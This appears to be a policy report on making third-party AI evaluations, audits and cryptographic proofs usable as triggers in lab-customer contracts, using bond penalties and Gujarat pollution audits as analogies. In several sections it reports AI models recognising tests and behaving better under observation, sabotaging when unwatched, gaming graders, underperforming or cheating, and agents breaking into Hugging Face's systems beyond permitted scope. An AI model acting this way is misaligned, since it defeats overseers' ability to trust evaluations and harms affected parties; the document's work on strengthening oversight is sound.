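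In June 2021 Enel borrowed €1bn until 2027 at zero interest. The rate would stay at zero if its power plants emitted no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gas per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2023, according to WBCSD's *Enel successfully places a triple-tranche 3.25 billion euro sustainability*. Other bonds and several loans used the same target.

Enel reported 160 grams. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* noted that this was still far below Enel's 229 grams in 2022 and 365 grams in 2017. The penalty applied even though Enel blamed the miss on the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had led it to burn more coal than planned.

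| Debt | Amount | Increase in rate | Extra interest per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five euro bonds | €5.75bn | 0.25 percentage points | €14.4m |
| Five dollar bonds | $4.75bn | 0.25 percentage points | $11.9m |
| Largest credit facility | €13.5bn | 0.05 percentage points | Up to €6.75m, if Enel borrowed all of it |

The bond amounts come from Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*, and the credit facility amounts come from Bloomberg's *Enel Faces Higher Rate on €13.5 Billion Loan After Emission Miss*. TwentyFour Asset Management put the total cost on the bonds at about €83m over their remaining lives.

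Verification worked well here, even though Enel published the figure that cost it the money. Hiding 12 grams would have been difficult because grid operators, suppliers and regulators have records of a power company's output and fuel use, and European plants must report verified emissions to take part in the EU's carbon market. Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reported that analysts at the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute had judged in October 2023 that Enel was "highly unlikely" to meet the target. They estimated the extra interest at $27m a year, very close to the total for the ten bonds.

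The bondholders also had a reason to want an accurate figure, because they earned more if Enel missed its target. On the day Enel announced the increase, one of the affected bonds did better than a similar Enel bond with no link to the target. A lab that issued a bond with a safety target would likewise have creditors who wanted to find its failures. That is useful if they can get the evidence, and the lab could give them the right to request a second test at no extra cost. Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would have the opposite incentive, because they lose their money when somebody proves a disaster.

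### Targets that cost little to miss

It is much less clear whether the penalty influenced Enel. Enel generates roughly 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so emitting 12 grams less for each would have meant cutting about 2.4 million tonnes. The €83m penalty comes to about €35 for each of those tonnes. European carbon permits cost more than €80 a tonne on average in 2023, so Enel already had a stronger reason to burn less coal at its European plants. The penalty was also all or nothing, so Enel would have saved nothing on its bonds by getting down to 149 grams. Such a penalty gives a company that expects to miss by a wide margin no reason to narrow the gap.

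Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in the World Bank working paper *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that some issuers choose late target dates or keep the right to repay early. Both make the penalty smaller still by shortening the time for which the issuer might have to pay the higher rate. The example below shows the effect for an invented ten-year, €100m bond with the same penalty as Enel's, assuming that the higher rate starts as soon as the company misses its target.

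| Target date | Early repayment | Extra interest after a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of year 3 | None | €1.75m |
| End of year 8 | None | €0.5m |
| End of year 8 | Company repays at the end of year 8 | €0 |

To stop a borrower from repaying early to avoid interest, a contract can add the missed interest to the sum due. Late target dates are harder to object to, since some projects do take eight years.

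*Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compared sustainability-linked bonds with similar ordinary bonds. It found that issuers paid less interest on average, and that many saved more than the largest penalty they could owe. If the company in the table borrowed at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower because of its target, it would save €1m over ten years. With a target date in year 8, it would still save money overall if it did nothing to meet the target and paid the full penalty.

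Some penalties are larger. Public Power Corporation, a Greek utility, missed a target in 2022 and had to pay an extra 0.5 percentage points on €775m of debt, or about €4m a year, according to S&P Global (2023). But Enel kept to 0.25 points when it borrowed again in January 2024. One of the new bonds has two targets for the end of 2026, according to FinancialReports. Enel must cut its emissions to 125 grams, and at least 80% of its investment over three years must count as green under EU rules. The rate rises by 0.25 points if Enel misses either target or both, so if it knows that it will miss one, meeting the other would not reduce its interest bill.

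An outside verifier can't correct any of this, because its job is to check the number against the target. The same problem would arise if a lab promised its lenders a certain score on a safety test. The lab would know far better than the lenders what score it was likely to get, and could offer a target it had almost reached already.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Enel's reviewer had little chance to help its client because so many other people could see the result, but auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had much more. After a 1996 court order, industrial plants that could cause serious pollution had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The regulator licensed the auditors and limited how many consecutive years each could work for the same plant.

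Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), reports on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
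- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were closer to the repeat measurements.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reported readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

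Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Average plant emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of keeping its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases, since the worst polluters had the most to lose from more accurate reports.

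Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. Incentives therefore explain at least part of the false reporting, and the regulator could not have solved the problem just by striking a few dishonest firms off its list.

The share of violations a verifier catches can greatly change the payment a contract needs. In the $10m order, a payment of $7.5m was enough to make the lab do its safety work if the verifier always recognised the bad state. Gujarat's old auditors caught 7 in 59 violations, or about 12%, assuming every violation they reported was real. If the verifier caught the same share, the payment would have to rise to about $63m. If a reform then removed 80% of the missed violations, the verifier would catch about 82%, and $9.1m would be enough. A lab could pay $9.1m on a $10m order, but probably not $63m.

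### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show which of its changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The repeat measurements may have produced nearly all of the effect, and auditors hired by the plants might have been just as honest if they had expected somebody to check. Or central payment may have been enough. Pay for accuracy started only in the second year, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect either, since by then auditors had spent a year learning how often the engineers came back.

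A lab might agree to repeat tests but insist on choosing its own evaluator. We can't tell from the Gujarat results how much of the benefit, if any, this partial version of the reform would produce.

Credit ratings give some separate evidence about the effect of who pays. In 1970 Moody's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay, began charging the companies it rated, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Nobody had assigned the agencies at random or repeated their work, so the change in who paid was probably enough by itself to shift their judgement. The effect was much smaller than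 the collapse of honest reporting in Gujarat, perhaps because investors could eventually see which borrowers defaulted.

A second experiment, which the team ran in Gujarat over much the same period, suggests that more inspections do not always reduce pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues arranged for the regulator to inspect a random group of plants about twice as often as usual. The inspectors found more violations, but average emissions hardly changed. Most of the extra violations were too small to lead to a serious penalty, and the regulator had already been good at finding the extreme cases. Honest measurement changes behaviour only when the result leads to a penalty that the plant fears. The auditors' reports in the audit experiment changed behaviour because they went to an authority that could shut a factory. A private contract would have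 to create its own penalty, through its payment or a right to suspend.

Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. A lab and its customer could do the same without a regulator. Each would pay half of a fixed fee into an account before testing began, and a third party would draw the evaluator's name from an agreed list. Random assignment is less effective if the list is short. Gujarat had many audit firms and hundreds of plants, so no audit firm depended heavily on any one plant. If three evaluators all depend on the same four or five labs for work, an evaluator chosen at random may still hesitate to upset a lab that could hire it for something else next year.

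### Measuring the same thing twice

Auditors in Gujarat could be paid for accuracy because a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose an honest auditor's reading and a later check fall on different sides of the pollution limit 10% of the time. Over 20 repeat visits, the checks would contradict that auditor about twice on average, and the chance of ten or more contradictions would be less than 1 in 100,000. A regulator could therefore withdraw the bonus or licence of an auditor contradicted that often, with little risk of punishing an honest one.

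Missed debt payments are still easier to verify, because the borrower, its bank, the bondholders and their trustee all have records of the same payment. Even in the Novo Banco case, where the reviewers had to interpret a difficult clause, they knew the bonds had been transferred.

Some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 95% of a list of dangerous requests, a second evaluator can send the same list to the same model. But the lab has to keep that version available and give the second evaluator the same access. It may have replaced the model by then, since a model is easier to replace than a factory's chimney.

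Repeating a test also catches only verifiers who misreport the result. A factory manager who knows when inspectors are coming can run the plant more cleanly that day, so two honest inspectors will record the same misleading figure. A model that can detect a test could similarly behave better during it, without any help from the lab. If it sabotages work only when it finds no sign of being watched, the second evaluator will confirm the first one's clean report, and both will earn their bonus for accuracy.

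## Third-party evaluation of AI models as a contract trigger

Outside evaluators already test how AI models behave on set tasks, audit labs' safety practices, and occasionally investigate incidents. Most write for the public, governments or the labs themselves. If a contract used their findings to decide who owes $10m, evaluators would need to be right more often and withstand more pressure than when their reports only inform readers.

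### How often a model guesses

Some AI behaviour is already easy to measure. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, asks each model factual questions and counts how often, when the model did not answer correctly, it guessed instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

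This number is nearly ready for use in a contract. The questions have known answers, the tester needs no more access than a paying customer has, and a second firm could repeat the test on the same version of the model. The differences are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about two percentage points for a model that misses 1,000 questions and guesses on 11% of them.

Chance is more likely to affect the result when the true rate is close to the threshold. Suppose a lab owes money if its model's measured guessing rate exceeds 15%, and the true rate is 14%. If the rate is measured on 1,000 missed questions, the lab has about an 18% chance of failing through bad luck. With 10,000, the chance is well below 1%.

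The contract would also need a minimum score for correct answers, because a model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero. A lower guessing rate also doesn't always mean fewer false answers. Suppose one model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, guesses wrongly on half of the other 40, and declines the rest. It gives 20 false answers. Another model answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 30% of the other 80, so it gives 24 false answers.

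The parties should also specify how much effort the model uses on each question. Artificial Analysis ran Astra and Opus at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so even these published figures were not all measured at the same setting.

### Which chatbot gave the answer

A test of chatbots' election answers shows how a simple measurement can lead to a dispute. NPR reported in November 2026 that testers working for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

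Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. Because Anthropic's objection was about which product the testers had examined, a judge could have agreed that every answer was wrong without knowing whether the test was fair.

In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through their developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun (*AI doesn't have all the answers*) that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

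Suppose a contract charges a lab when more than 20% of its model's answers are wrong. If 33% are wrong through an interface that lacks certain safeguards and 17% through one that has them, the lab owes money only when the test uses the first interface. The contract should therefore name the interface the customer uses, as the US government does when it tests the system its own staff work with. It should also require any retest to be done quickly, because the right answer to a question about a voting deadline changes once the deadline has passed.

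Even if a contract names the interface, the model behind it can change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that labs have updated models during evaluations, and that providers have swapped in weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Evaluators often cannot detect these changes.

### What a test's mistakes cost

Wrong answers about elections are common enough to count, but the bad state in the $10m order is rarer, with a probability of 2% if the lab does its safety work and 10% if it does not. A test for the bad state will sometimes miss it and sometimes flag it when it has not occurred. The detection rate is how often the test flags the bad state when it has occurred, and the false alarm rate is how often the test flags it when it has not.

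A lab that does the work has to pay with probability

0.02 × detection rate + 0.98 × false alarm rate.

A lab that skips the work has to pay with probability

0.10 × detection rate + 0.90 × false alarm rate.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the work reduces the chance of paying by 0.08 × (detection rate − false alarm rate). Since the work costs $0.6m, the lab will do it only if

T ≥ $0.6m / (0.08 × (detection rate − false alarm rate)).

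With a perfect test, the bracket equals one and T is $7.5m, as before. If the false alarm rate is as high as the detection rate, no payment is large enough, because the test result does not depend on what the lab did.

| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Smallest T | Payments that fall in the good state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $7.5m | None |
| Imperfect | 60% | 5% | $13.6m | 80% |
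| Imperfect, and a second test must agree | 36% | 0.25% | $21.0m | 25% |
| Weak | 20% | 5% | $50m | 92% |

Even with the fairly good test in the second row, four payments in five go to a customer whose model behaved well and who has lost nothing. When the lab does the work, good states are 49 times as common as bad ones, so a false alarm rate of 5% produces far more payments than the real cases do. A careful lab would pay out $0.83m per order on average, compared with $0.15m under a perfect test, and would want a higher price to compensate. The customer would also have a reason to favour an evaluator who raises many false alarms.

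The third row shows a contract in which the lab pays only if two tests both flag the bad state, assuming their mistakes are independent. The smallest T rises by about half, but the careful lab's average payment falls to $0.20m because the two tests rarely both give a false alarm. This is probably the better contract if the lab can afford $21m, but if it can't, requiring a second test removes its reason to do the safety work.

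### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this normally confounds the measurement of many of a model's dispositions. Regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests, and Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed it as the "Volkswagen problem". Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what they had done, a lab may not know that its model behaves differently under test, so a threat to punish dishonesty would not help.

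Test recognition can greatly reduce the detection rate. Suppose an evaluator would catch 60% of bad models if none of them recognised the test, but a bad model recognises two tests in three and behaves well in those. The detection rate falls to 20%. The false alarm rate stays at 5%, because false alarms come from good models, which don't change their behaviour when they recognise a test. T then has to be $50m, five times the price of the order. The customer also learns very little from the result, since a pass lowers the probability of the bad state only from 2% to 1.7% and a fail raises it only to about 7.5%.

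Training can make a model more likely to do what its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluator Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Such a model could do well on a contract's safety test by working out what the test rewards, then behave differently with the customer. The experiment covered one training run of an older model, so it doesn't measure any test's detection rate on a current one. But it suggests that a detection rate measured on today's model may be too high for its successor.

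Evaluators can recover some of the information they lose when a model recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues train new beliefs into a model instead of stating them in the test, so the test contains fewer clues that it is a test. They suggest that the same approach could measure other dispositions that test recognition usually hides. But an evaluator would have to retrain a copy of the model, and labs seldom allow that.

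Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. But a lab's own answers are weaker evidence when it would lose $50m by answering differently.

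### Access without a fee

METR publishes more about its terms than most evaluators do. Its policy is to take no money from AI companies and no donations from the staff of leading labs, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. It is funded by other donations, and in August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced commitments of about $71m made in the previous six months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations carried out in partnership with labs between 2023 and September 2026, and three of Chinese models carried out with no company involvement.

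METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. Each lab let METR use its most capable internal models, see their raw reasoning, and read confidential information about how it used and monitored them. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for the company's approval, but the agreements for this assessment did not give the labs a right to approve the public report.

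Each lab could also withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved confidential information for inclusion. The labs could redact or anonymise this information, and METR would mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the labs. It said it relies on good working relationships with them.

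These were reasonable terms for a first attempt, and METR's openness about them makes the report more credible. But the same terms would not work in a contract, which needs a verdict on a named lab even when the lab dislikes it. A lab that expected to fail could withdraw silently and keep its money. Also, although METR does not depend on labs' money, it needs their permission for the next evaluation.

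Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception, so of all the evaluators its work is closest to the problem of hidden sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count it among the few private groups with deeper access than ordinary users. As of January 2026, the deepest access they knew any evaluator to have was testing through a developer interface, the models' reasoning, versions without safety refusals, a few internal documents, one staff interview and some private assurances. They say that evaluators generally depend on philanthropy and payments from labs, and that confidential contracts often limit what evaluators may disclose. Their paper has co-authors from METR, Apollo and the insurance start-up AIUC, which all have an interest in more auditing, but they write frankly about how limited current practice is.

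The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and about £66m a year in public funding, so it does not need labs' money. It has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, in some cases with access to their reasoning and to internal documents. Brundage and colleagues say it publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments' evaluators do, though still selectively. According to OpenAI, AISI told the company in summer 2026 about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope during a routine hacking test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another lab's. Findings like these would interest a customer, but AISI decides what to test and when, and a private contract cannot oblige it to deliver a verdict.

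### Investigating after an incident

An investigator has an advantage over a tester because the model has already acted and may have left a record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited METR to examine what the agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run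 the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It published its findings four weeks after the two sides agreed on the scope.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. An investigation like this one could serve as the trigger for a contract that requires the lab to pay whenever its agents break into someone else's systems, but not for one that requires payment only if the lab was careless, because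 nobody examined how careful the lab had been.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants broader investigations, in which outside researchers would run every model involved, search the training data and interview staff, and that these could take weeks or months. A contract could allow for this delay by holding the disputed money in escrow until the investigators finish.

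OpenAI could redact any non-public information in METR's published findings except the general terms of the work. METR also says that the transcripts were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and that some errors probably remain. A lab facing a large payment would use that admission in court.

The most serious difficulty is that OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and no contract payment depended on the result. METR writes that its concern about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls. If a finding had cost OpenAI $50m, the company might have shared fewer transcripts or not invited METR at all. Evaluators have therefore probably learned more from voluntary work than they would if the same labs had money at stake and could still refuse to cooperate.

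A contract can give the evaluator a right of access before anyone knows what the evaluation will find. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The contract could go further and treat an unjustified refusal as a failed test. A court would not need to understand AI to establish that a lab refused to hand over a transcript.

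| Evaluator's work | Access | Who paid | Freedom to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, four labs, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, confidential information | Donors | No approval needed, but labs could redact or withdraw |
| METR, Hugging Face incident | Transcripts and interviews, but not the main model | Donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI could redact |
| Apollo Research, model tests | Mostly a developer interface, sometimes reasoning | Philanthropy and labs, for the field in general | Often limited by contract |
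| UK AISI, model tests | Some reasoning and internal documents | The UK government | Publishes selectively |

Evaluators have begun to standardise such terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations to which METR staff contributed. A contract could require the evaluator to meet AEF-1, so the parties would not have to negotiate each term.

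### Four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit think tank that wants every leading lab to undergo outside audits. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, announced it in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines an audit as a rigorous check of a lab's safety and security claims, systems and practices, using confidential information. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5m, including donations from AI company employees, which METR would refuse. AVERI's main paper relies on published work and its authors' experience, so it did not require any lab to grant access, and no lab could veto its publication.

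Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What could escape the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months, with a developer interface and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
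| AAL-2 | Months, with a partial view of the model's workings, test logs and staff interviews | $1m or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

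In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since tested some safeguards directly. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

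The audit's level affects whether it will catch a lab that secretly changes a failed safety test into a pass. An AAL-1 auditor takes the lab's statements largely at face value and would miss the change. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the lab's tests. If the lab ran 50 tests and falsified one, an auditor who repeats ten has only a one in five chance of including the falsified test. Catching most deliberate concealment requires AAL-3, where Brundage and colleagues also insist that someone other than the lab pays the auditor.

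Like AIUC's certificates, audits go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, and a contract that relies on an audit would need the same rule.

### Checking only some of the lab's denials

These costs are high for a single $10m order, where the safety work is worth $1m more than it costs. An AAL-1 audit would use up 30% to 60% of that gain, and an AAL-2 audit all of it.

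Townsend's random checks could reduce the expense. If an evaluator checks the lab's denials with probability q, the total due from a lab caught lying must be at least

T / q.

If T is $7.5m and one denial in four is checked, that is $30m. If an audit costs $450,000, the expected cost of auditing falls from about $440,000 per order to $110,000.

But checking one denial in four with the imperfect test above gives an overall detection rate of 15% and a false alarm rate of 1.25%, which raises the total a lab owes when caught to $54.5m. If the model recognises tests and the test itself has a detection rate of only 20%, the total is $200m. Random checks therefore save money only where evaluators are accurate and labs can afford very large penalties.

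Customers could share an audit instead. If a lab has 100 customers for the same model, a $1m audit costs each of them $10,000. The same $0.6m of safety work may also protect all of them. In that case, the payments in all 100 contracts must total $13.6m under the imperfect test, so each contract needs a payment of only $136,000. That would be enough to make the lab careful but would cover very little of a $20m loss. Each customer would prefer the others to pay for the audit, so somebody has to organise it.

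### Paying for the work instead of the result

The parties could make payment depend on whether the lab did the safety work rather than on how the model later behaves. The original problem was that the customer could not see the lab's effort, and auditors can check that directly by examining the lab's practices.

Suppose an auditor finds a fault in 80% of labs that skipped the work and, by mistake, in 10% of labs that did it. Doing the work then reduces a lab's chance of paying by 70 percentage points, so a payment of about $0.86m is enough to make the work worthwhile for the lab. If the contract relied on a test of the model's behaviour instead, the payment would have to be $13.6m or $50m.

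Tying the payment to an audit instead of the disaster itself helps most when disasters are rare. When the bad state was a hundred times rarer, a lab needed to face a payment of $750m even if a court could verify the outcome perfectly. The audit payment stays at $0.86m because it depends on the cost of the work and the auditor's accuracy, not on how rare the disaster is. Labs could pay that amount, and they would owe it before anyone was hurt.

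A payment of $0.86m does not compensate a customer that has lost $20m, so the customer would also need insurance. An insurer can cover the whole loss without making the lab careless if the lab has to do the work to pass its audit.

The main drawback is that the contract now pays for work that people believe is useful, whether or not it is. If the probability of the bad state stays at 10% whatever the lab does, the customer has paid $0.6m and received nothing. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have long been criticized for checking procedures while missing deeper problems. If a lab can satisfy its auditor with $0.1m of paperwork, the contract gives it no reason to spend another $0.5m on the real work. The lab may also neglect useful research that the audit does not cover, just as an agent paid for one task neglects others.

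Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly clear a lab's best-known product while a riskier model runs inside the lab with wider permissions. They therefore recommend auditing the whole company, which is more informative but is part of the reason the higher levels cost so much.

An auditor may judge its own advice. Before Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $27m from it for consulting and $25m for auditing, and audited work it had helped to design. The AI evaluator METR has helped several labs develop their safety policies, although it takes no fees. A contract could require an auditor that had no part in writing the policies it examines.

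Despite these problems, audits of practices are probably the better trigger for hidden faults in a model, because behavioural tests for those faults are so weak. The guessing rate has a good test, so paying for the result makes more sense there and leaves the lab free to find the cheapest way to improve it.

### Licensed verifiers

Several American legislatures have considered licensing third-party organisations that evaluate AI models. Fathom, which promotes the idea, describes a system in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts called independent verification organisations compete to verify them, and labs volunteer for verification in return for a trusted certificate and greater legal clarity.

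California has the most detailed plans. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the state's legislature passed a bill sponsored by Fathom. A California Assembly analysis describes a commission that would register AI auditors and write two sets of standards: minimum standards for compliance with California law, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. Only auditors that the state had designated as independent verification organisations would judge whether a system went beyond the minimum.

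A contract could use these standards. A customer might agree to pay $10m for a model that meets the minimum standards and $11m for one that also meets the advanced ones. The two sides would not have to define safety themselves, and a court would only need to check the certificate to enforce the contract.

Other states have moved more cautiously. According to Fathom, Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. A bill from the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have required verifiers to disclose their funders and to check that their boards were sufficiently independent of the AI industry. The law Virginia enacted, *Chapter 426*, only ordered a study, due by November 2026.

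US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would require independent verification organisations to hold a licence (Digital Policy Alert, *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation*, 2026). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license them to oversee catastrophic risk from the most advanced models (Fathom, *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*).

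A licence can exclude incompetent verifiers, but a lab could still pick the most lenient licensed one, as Gujarat's factories could. Brundage and colleagues propose a public body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They do not recommend a specific way to pay auditors, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

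Under the federal draft, a verifier that found a serious breach or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could seek an injunction or penalties. A customer whose payment depended on such a finding would need its own right to receive the notice.

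## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what a model did

Even a careful evaluator learns nothing about the model a customer uses if the lab or a reseller later switches to a different one. The lab could also change the score before anyone else sees it. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways to prove which model produced a reply and what score the model got, so that a customer or a judge does not have to take the lab's word for either.

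### Did the customer get the right model?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises one model but secretly uses another, such as a version with 8 billion parameters instead of one with 70 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. A good audit catches the substitution, rarely accuses an honest provider, and still works when the provider tries to evade it.

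The substitution is harder to catch if the provider swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, presents an audit for this case that needs only the text of the replies. The auditor sends 200 prompts, then uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers also alter replies, for instance by changing how randomly the model picks its words, but such changes tend to make all the replies more surprising or all less so. The auditor corrects for this common shift and counts the replies that are still very surprising.

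When a provider sent 10% of requests to a substitute model, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and used one graphics processor (GPU) for a few minutes. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the audit never caught a 10% swap and caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time.

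Where the audit works, a contract needs only a modest penalty to deter cheating. Suppose a provider would save $50,000 by swapping 10% of a customer's requests. In a setting with a detection rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the penalty has to be only $50,000 / (0.69 − 0.002), or about $73,000. False alarms add up if the customer audits often. At a false alarm rate of 6.9% per audit, an honest provider audited monthly has a 58% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. Requiring a second audit to confirm the first would cut the monthly risk to about 0.5%, if the errors are independent.

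The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, which rules out closed models such as Claude. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares the tools a model chooses in prepared situations with those chosen by a trusted reference. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its tests. The method could expose a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model, but a customer who suspects the lab itself has no independent source for the reference.

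### A fingerprint of the weights

A lab can publish a cryptographic fingerprint that identifies its model without revealing it. To make the fingerprint, the lab runs the model's weights file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second model with the same string. If the contract contains the string, an expert who later sees the file can confirm that it is the agreed model.

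Most proof systems build the fingerprint as a tree. The lab divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. The lab can later show that one block belongs to the model without revealing the others. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that fingerprinting a model with 400 billion parameters took 39 minutes. The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes, and the lab can use the fingerprint for about 16 million requests before needing a new one.

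Anyone can compare two fingerprints without trusting the lab, but a fingerprint alone doesn't show which model is running on the lab's servers. A harmless update also changes the fingerprint as much as a dangerous one does. If test results lapse whenever the fingerprint changes, the contract should state which updates need only a short retest.

### Proving where a reply came from

The next step is to prove that the model with the published fingerprint produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which does this with a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check and that reveals nothing about the weights.

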